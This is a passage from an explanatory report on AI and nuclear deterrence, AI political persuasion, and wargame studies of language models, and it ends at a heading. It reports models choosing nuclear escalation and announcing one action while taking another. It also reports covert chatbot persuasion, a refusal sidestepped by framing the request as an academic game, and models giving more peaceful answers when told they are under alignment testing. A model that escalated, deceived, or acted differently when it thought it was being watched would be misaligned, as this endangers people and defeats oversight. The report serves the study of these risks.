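Submarines have not always been so safe. For parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center brief. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. So a navy's submarines can become trackable, at least for a time, without any change in the physics of the ocean.

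Assessments from 2026 disagree about whether AI could cause this to happen again. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites that look for wakes, and laser satellites that detect submarines up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. But submarines leave visible wakes only in certain conditions, lasers need clear weather, and the drones would still have the communication problems that Horowitz and colleagues described.

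In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. One possible route is superconductors, materials that can be used to make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but now need severe cooling. AI is starting to help search for ones that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

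This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and its result depends almost entirely on the assumed speed. If AI only doubled the rate of progress, the field would make 20 years of progress by 2040. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. If that estimate assumes research at its usual pace, a tenfold acceleration could fit those 20 years of research into two. But new sensors also have to be built and tested at sea, and AI may speed up that work much less than design.

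### The chance that no weapon survives

If A's chance of destroying each of the 100 trucks rises from 90 to 99 percent, its chance of destroying all of them rises from about 0.003 percent to about 37 percent. At 95 percent per truck, it is only 0.6 percent. The last few percentage points therefore raise A's chance of destroying them all far more than all the earlier ones, and B's decoys and tunnels can be effective even if they save only a few trucks.

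B can also build more launchers. If A has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, doubling the number from 100 to 200 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 percent. Lieber and Press oppose further cuts to nuclear arsenals partly because cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are seeking to deploy more strategic weapons. North Korea has tried a different type of launcher, test-firing from a train in 2021. Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* interprets the test as an attempt to make the country's arsenal more likely to survive.

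These figures assume that the outcome for each truck is independent of the others, and that assumption matters as much as the number of launchers. Suppose A's tracking system has a 90 percent chance of working as planned, which would give A a 99 percent chance of destroying each truck. In the other 10 percent of cases, B has found a way to fool the system, and A's chance against each truck is only 9 percent. A's overall chance of destroying any given truck is still 90 percent, and ten trucks still survive on average. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 percent to 33 percent, and A also runs a 10 percent risk of facing about 91 surviving trucks.

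Correlated outcomes therefore make both a perfect attack and a disastrous one more likely, and neither government can calculate these chances from an average success rate alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build human-level AI, includes a formula for when a first strike would seem worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the opponent, D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the attack succeeds, and V is the smallest gain that would justify attacking. If I is small enough to ignore, the attacker would have to value victory at 1.7 times D when π is 37 percent, and at about 38,000 times D when π is 0.003 percent.

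The formula treats retaliation by one missile the same as retaliation by fifty. It also assumes that A loses nothing by waiting, but a government that expects an attack might accept worse odds. In peacetime, few governments would want to take even the better of these gambles. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes the optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small risk of retaliation is enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a state with a large technological lead might be able to disarm a rival, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

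### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A missile shield would let A attack with less accurate tracking. Suppose each surviving truck fires one warhead, and the shield has an 80 percent chance of stopping each one. If A has a 90 percent chance of destroying each truck, the shield raises its chance of escaping retaliation from 0.003 percent to 13 percent. If A has a 99 percent chance, the shield raises it from 37 percent to 82 percent. The shield would do less against a submarine that survived with 200 warheads, since about 40 would get through.

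As *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union came to see missile defences as a threat to the balance between the two countries, and limited those defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

The Golden Dome plan includes interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. The United States considered a similar system called Brilliant Pebbles in the 1980s but abandoned it because of the cost. Operators of such a shield could use AI classifiers to try to tell warheads from decoys, which is difficult because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path above the atmosphere. They could also use AI optimisation software to assign interceptors to targets.

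Pimpale thinks AI's largest effect would be on price. If B can add a missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, B can always afford to overwhelm A's defenses. In Pimpale's example, AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000, so A can outbuild B instead.

That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. A also needs extra interceptors, because those in low orbit circle the Earth and most are out of reach of B's missiles at any moment. If one in 50 is close enough, A has to buy 50 for each one it can use.

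Even the tenfold figure looks optimistic. Pimpale supports it with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration and sales take 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all this work for free, the remaining costs would still be between a third and a half of today's. Cutting costs to a tenth would also require much cheaper manufacturing. Pimpale expects some of this, since many aerospace parts cost far more than their materials, and thinks military products have more unnecessary costs. But factories, launches and tests would limit the savings.

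### Fear of vulnerability

B's suspicion that A can track its missiles is dangerous even if mistaken. A would find it hard to dispel that suspicion, because A will not reveal its best sensors and cannot easily prove that it lacks a secret capability. Besides building more missiles, B may put its forces on higher alert or let field commanders launch without waiting for the president. Either step makes an accidental war more likely, especially if B's radars give a false alarm.

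Geist and Lohn suggest that the ability to track missile launchers might be more dangerous when it almost works than when it works. B could ignore A's tracking if it were plainly useless, and might have to give in during a crisis if it were perfect. But if the tracking might find most of B's launchers, B has a reason to use them before it loses them, and A may feel pressure to attack during the few minutes when it thinks it can see them all.

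Around 2000, Russia expected mobile missiles to keep its deterrent safe and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. By the time Geist and Lohn wrote, it had changed course and begun developing a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. They link this change to fears that American forces could find the mobile launchers. Because silos are easy to locate, the Sarmat gives Russia more reason to launch during an attack instead of waiting for it to end.

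Russia also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that might use AI to avoid American defences. President Putin presented it as a response to American missile defence. Horowitz and colleagues thought it would reassure Russia only slightly, because it can reach only coastal targets. These weapons are evidence that fear of American technology can influence what Russia builds. They are weaker evidence that fear of AI does, because Russia was also worried about missile defence and accurate conventional weapons.

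Efforts to track nuclear launchers can frighten states that are not the intended target. The United States wants to be able to find the launchers of smaller nuclear powers, such as North Korea, but Russia and China worry that the same technology could later find theirs. They may respond by building weapons that threaten countries with no part in the original dispute. This spillover can happen even if the tracking never works.

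### How better surveillance could make war less likely

Surveillance can also reassure rival countries. During the Cold War, each superpower used satellites to check that the other was keeping to arms-control treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a case in which satellites were not enough. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

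AI could make this kind of checking easier, for instance by searching satellite pictures for new silos. Geist and Lohn describe how better intelligence might even lead states to reduce their arsenals. If states could see that nobody was preparing a surprise attack, they might feel safe with fewer weapons, and their rivals would then have less to fear. This would require all the states involved to have peaceful intentions, similar access to intelligence and good reasons to trust their systems. If only A had better intelligence, B would feel more exposed. Participants in the RAND workshops expected the greatest danger just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood its limits.

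Verification can be slower than targeting. A can check a limit on launchers by counting B's trucks now and then, but to destroy them it has to know where each one was a few minutes ago. A day-old picture can help with the count, but a truck moving at 40 km/h could be 960 km away by now. So states could in principle allow satellites that photograph each road once a day while limiting fleets large enough to follow every truck.

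Pimpale doubts that a state with a large lead in AI would accept a limit on its satellites, since only its rival would seem to gain. But the leading state would also gain if the limit persuaded its rival not to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes.

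## Experiments on AI persuasion and public trust

Researchers can test AI propaganda in experiments, unlike AI's ability to find every missile truck in a real war, which they can only model. They show AI-written material to some people and not to others, then compare their answers. They have looked for changes in opinion, changes in behaviour, and lower trust in information of every kind. When researchers pay people to read or chat, AI changes many opinions and prompts some small actions. It has much less effect when people use it for their own purposes, and experiments have so far found little sign that it lowers trust in information generally.

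### Propaganda articles written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The team took six short articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other topics as style examples. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on each of the six topics.

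In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of six topics and, for comparison, also gave their views on the other four. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border. On average, 24.4 percent of people agreed with a claim without reading an article about it. Agreement was 47.4 percent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent among those who read GPT-3's version.

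GPT-3 did better with human help. Two of its 18 articles missed the point, and without them agreement was 45.6 percent, which was not statistically different from the original's. When the researchers improved the prompts and counted only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 percent. A real propagandist would probably do worse, because the researchers picked those articles after seeing how people responded.

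Since the human-written propaganda was about as persuasive as the AI-written propaganda, the experiment is mainly evidence that AI makes such articles cheaper to produce. Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement right after participants read the articles and did not follow up, and probably few participants had firm views on Saudi funding for the wall. But in three experiments with 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found that AI-written messages can also change opinions on more familiar and divisive issues, such as a carbon tax or an assault weapons ban (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025).

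### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to change their minds. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

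Models told only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence raised it by 10.6. A ten-point effect means that the average answer on the scale rose from, say, 45 to 55, not that one person in ten changed sides.

Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the chats' effect remained a month later.

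Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A propagandist could run such a model without a company monitoring its use, but would also need data from thousands of conversations to train the second model.

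Tailoring arguments to each person helped very little. CNAS expected in 2018 that software would use people's online behaviour to choose messages for them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' own explanations of their views, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the much larger British experiments. Propagandists may therefore gain little from sorting foreign voters by opinion and writing to each group separately.

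### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models filled their conversations with claims that a reader could check. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the instructions and training that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

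Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The combined chatbot would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

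The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on these experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model may make false claims because it runs out of good evidence when pushed to produce more and more of it. A propagandist would gain nothing by asking for lies, but would also have little reason to remove them.

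### Conversations with voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before real elections. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the model supported so they could compare people who had heard opposite sides.

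AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. It reports that a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, but a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives the figure as 2.3 points. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

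The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. The chatbots moved opposition voters in those countries by about ten points. Perhaps Americans had firmer opinions of Trump than Canadians or Poles had of their candidates. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Rand, a senior author, warned that such intentions are not the same as votes.

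Evidence mattered here too. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so these experiments did not test covert persuasion. But a foreign operator could reuse the method in other countries by changing the language and the candidates.

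The companies that make chatbots could in principle have them refuse to write political arguments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked leading models to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and the models agreed in every conversation. Refusing all such requests would be hard to justify, since people have many honest reasons to make them.

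### Chatbots against human persuaders

Good human persuaders could also run such conversations, so the uplift from AI depends on how well they do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in text conversations about British policy. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

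| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the debaters they had coached.

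This limits what AI can add to propaganda that relies on short social media posts. A fake account that writes 50 words at a time may be no more persuasive than a champion debater, but champion debaters are rare and expensive, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts.

### From opinions to actions

People who change their answers in a survey may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. After talking with a persuasive AI for about seven minutes, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group who discussed a neutral topic with an AI. In a second experiment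 with different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 percentage points.

Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, increased signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

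This suggests that an influence operation may more easily stir up people who already agree than convert opponents. However, the actions took little effort, and signing a petition during a paid survey is a much smaller step than joining a riot or changing a vote. A separate experiment for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested a somewhat more demanding action, giving money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

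### Attention outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to read or chat. Vargiu and Nai point out that in real political debate, many messages compete and people can ignore any of them. A covert foreign campaign has to reach an audience before it can persuade anyone. If it moves each person it reaches by ten points but reaches only one voter in a thousand, average opinion shifts by a hundredth of a point.

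Hundreds of millions of people consult popular chatbots every week, so someone who could change a chatbot's instructions would not need to build a following, as covert accounts must. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly, but they might miss a subtler change.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility with a chatbot they built themselves. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary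 version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). The single open conversation moved them by about 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved 21 percent of people to the chatbot's side. The estimate for covert persuasion was 1 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

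Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the platform to give the chatbot more chances to raise it, but 40 percent of the people in the covert group still never saw a mention of basic income. Even among those the arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot usually made its case in a few sentences, in the middle of a conversation about something else. Users also rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

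In their experiment, Velez and colleagues made covert persuasion easier by choosing an issue on which few Americans have fixed views and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They also made it harder, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. A chatbot has a better chance to persuade people when they ask it about politics directly, but they seldom do. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting.

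If a fifth of a country's voters used a biased chatbot and it changed the votes of one percent of them, 0.2 percent of all voters would switch, which could decide a very close election. But most foreign propagandists cannot rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that another country's voters use. They could instead fill the web with articles for chatbots to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues did not test this method but think it might have larger effects. A government with power over a company that makes a popular chatbot could bias its answers more directly.

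### Using AI to correct false beliefs

Conversations with AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, somewhat more than the effect of their own open conversation about basic income. These trials were also survey experiments, and outside a survey, someone who believes a conspiracy theory would have to agree to discuss it with a chatbot.

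People are harder to persuade when they distrust the persuader. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to argue against common misconceptions about economics and for the view that most academic economists hold. It was less successful with people who thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which participants who read a short warning before talking to a persuasive model were somewhat harder to persuade. Governments could use such warnings against foreign propaganda, but if people came to distrust chatbots in general, chatbots that correct falsehoods would also be less persuasive.

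Warnings work less well with fake videos. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that deepfakes, realistic videos made or altered with AI, still influenced people who had read and believed a warning. But the influence may be narrow and brief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes an experiment in which a fake video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi made viewers think worse of her without making them support the Capitol riot. Most of the damage to her reputation was temporary.

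### The liar's dividend

Fakes also make real evidence easier to deny, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Syria's president Bashar al-Assad tried to benefit from it when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic of dismissing a real scandal as fake in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real scandal, or watched a video of one, in which a former politician had said something offensive. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no reply.

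The tactic worked against written reports. The reply about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the reply that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

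The tactic mostly failed against video. The two experiments that included video tested both replies, and only one of these four tests found a benefit. In that test, held in November 2022 just after an election, the reply blamed opponents. People may have believed what they saw in the videos, but the wording could also have mattered, since saying that somebody forged a video is bolder than saying that a report is untrue.

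This protection may not last. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes was already falling, from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians did benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. People rated them as better leaders than politicians who apologised, but an apology may itself make a politician look weak. The two sets of results could therefore both be right even if people trust video as much as they did in 2021.

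The liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from calling true stories fake, may not depend heavily on deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a written story fake worked better than apologising and at least as well as denying it. So a politician might have gained something from a plain denial before AI existed. Journalists could remove that gain by fact-checking the politician's claim when they can verify the original evidence.

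Schiff and colleagues expected false denials to lower trust in the media as well, but found no such effect. Trust was already low, with between 23 and 33 percent of people in the comparison groups saying they trusted the media. Each participant also saw only one or two denials, whereas any erosion of trust would come from hundreds over several years. Researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer to look for that effect.

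Doubt about a single video can be dangerous even if most people still trust the media. Schiff and colleagues mention that in Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

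## Simulated crises and experiments on nuclear decisions

The persuasion experiments involved thousands of ordinary people, but one leader and a few advisers would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Researchers cannot create a nuclear crisis to test how AI would affect that leader and those advisers, so some put language models in charge of fictional countries, and others ask people how they would respond to machines that give advice or control weapons.

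There is no public evidence that any state has given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons for keeping humans in control. An enemy could fool a model with false inputs, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. But a model without any authority could still influence a leader by summarising intelligence or drawing up a list of options.

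### Early wargames and Payne's tournament

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented nations and scored each action by how far it escalated the conflict. Models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base explained a full nuclear attack by writing "I just want to have peace in the world." This version of GPT-4 lacks the extra training that turns a text predictor into a careful assistant, so its answers are weak evidence about the products a government might buy.

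Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in a game with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army, a balance loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

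On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action, and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the number assigned to each. A full-scale conventional assault was 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

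The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

### One crisis, turn by turn

In one of the shortest games, Claude played both State A, a rising power, and State B, a declining one. State B's instructions included a warning that backing down would bring challenges from all over the world.

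On turn 1, A pressed forward even though its army was weaker, reasoning that the opportunity might not come again. B made what it called a moderate opening move, expecting its reputation for unpredictability to keep A uncertain. A gained ground, and on turn 2 it aimed to keep its momentum while managing the risk of nuclear escalation.

The first nuclear-level move came on turn 4. By turn 5, A had lost its early gains and was 3.95 points behind, about one point from defeat. It reasoned that it could not win a purely conventional war, so it turned to nuclear signals. On the same turn, one of the two sides described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral, but then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

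On turn 6, one side noted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened the other's cities. On turn 7, A threatened B's major cities and demanded surrender, an action worth 850. B threatened A's military forces, an action worth 350. The difference of 500 gave A enough territory to win.

Under Payne's rules, a threat against cities counts as 350 until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, and more after that. Without the strikes on turn 5, A's final threat would have counted the same as B's.

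### How the rules and scenarios encouraged escalation

Some of Payne's scenarios had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for up to 40. The wins in this table exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it made a move ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
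|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side made a move ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike. Payne describes this as near-universal nuclear use, but threats against cities also rank above tactical strikes, so the count may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing slightly less extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

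The scoring partly explains this. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models received the outcome of each turn but not the numbers.

The game also largely leaves out second-strike capability. An all-out nuclear attack counts as mutual destruction only if both sides order one on the same turn. If only one side does, that side can gain enough territory to win. An attack that real leaders would avoid for fear of retaliation could therefore look like a winning move.

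GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines is the result most relevant to safety testing, because a model that looked harmless in one set of scenarios was dangerous in another. But the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they were warned of the destruction of the regime and advised that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

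One of the accidents happened in the scenario about regime destruction. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 threatened to use nuclear weapons but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini predicted another conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities.

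Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models planned to exploit the impression of recklessness. A human leader might do the same, but might also phone the opponent, which the game did not allow.

### The same model in three tests

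Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or a score. They used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied which country the model was advising, and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

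*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) took the opposite approach by making a nuclear attack guarantee victory without any risk of retaliation. The model advised the only nuclear-armed state on the last turn of a fictional contest over a resource. The instructions stressed that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Some models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

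GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, depending on the scenario and language, but chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. In Payne's games without deadlines, it rarely went as far as a tactical strike and lost to every rival. These results are compatible because the studies tested it in very different situations. None of the studies measures how often GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear war to a real government.

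Smaller changes have less consistent effects. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country the models advised had a larger effect. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The difference need not be a flaw, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

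Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results cannot show whether the models threatened nuclear attack more often than people would. The fixed choices also left out some things diplomats do. In a small rerun that let models propose other responses, they did so in 19 percent of crisis answers, mostly by combining the listed options or adding conditions to them.

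### Training or instructing models to be restrained

If the set-up can push models toward war, a government might also be able to push them away from it. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's caution probably came from training in which people rewarded answers they considered helpful and harmless, though only OpenAI could confirm this. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne calls this behaviour passive, but it led to one of the best outcomes in the tournament for the people of the two invented states.

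The same caution failed against other models. Claude kept escalating because it had learned to predict that GPT-5.2 would back down. A government might therefore want its rival to have cautious AI advisers while it uses bolder ones itself. If both governments choose bolder advisers, both are in more danger, which is another version of the security dilemma.

The restraint a model learns in training can also be limited to some kinds of decisions. Claude was among the least forceful models in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, but it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

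Instructions also have large effects. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding one sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of victory and support at home then affected the ratings less, but civilian deaths did not clearly affect them more overall.

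This supports the idea that a government could get more cautious advice simply by asking for it. It also suggests that a model may give more peaceful answers in a safety test than in real use if it recognises the test.

Instructions can make a model more or less likely to launch nuclear weapons. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English when its side was already winning and had no need to. It launched in 93 percent when told to write out all its analysis in English, but in 37 percent when told to write it in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English. In the Japanese runs, its reasoning more often mentioned moral objections to killing millions. Language made no such difference for GPT-5.2 and four other models, most of which launched in nearly every run. An official who wanted a more warlike answer could look for a prompt or a model that produced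 it.

### Advice from a machine

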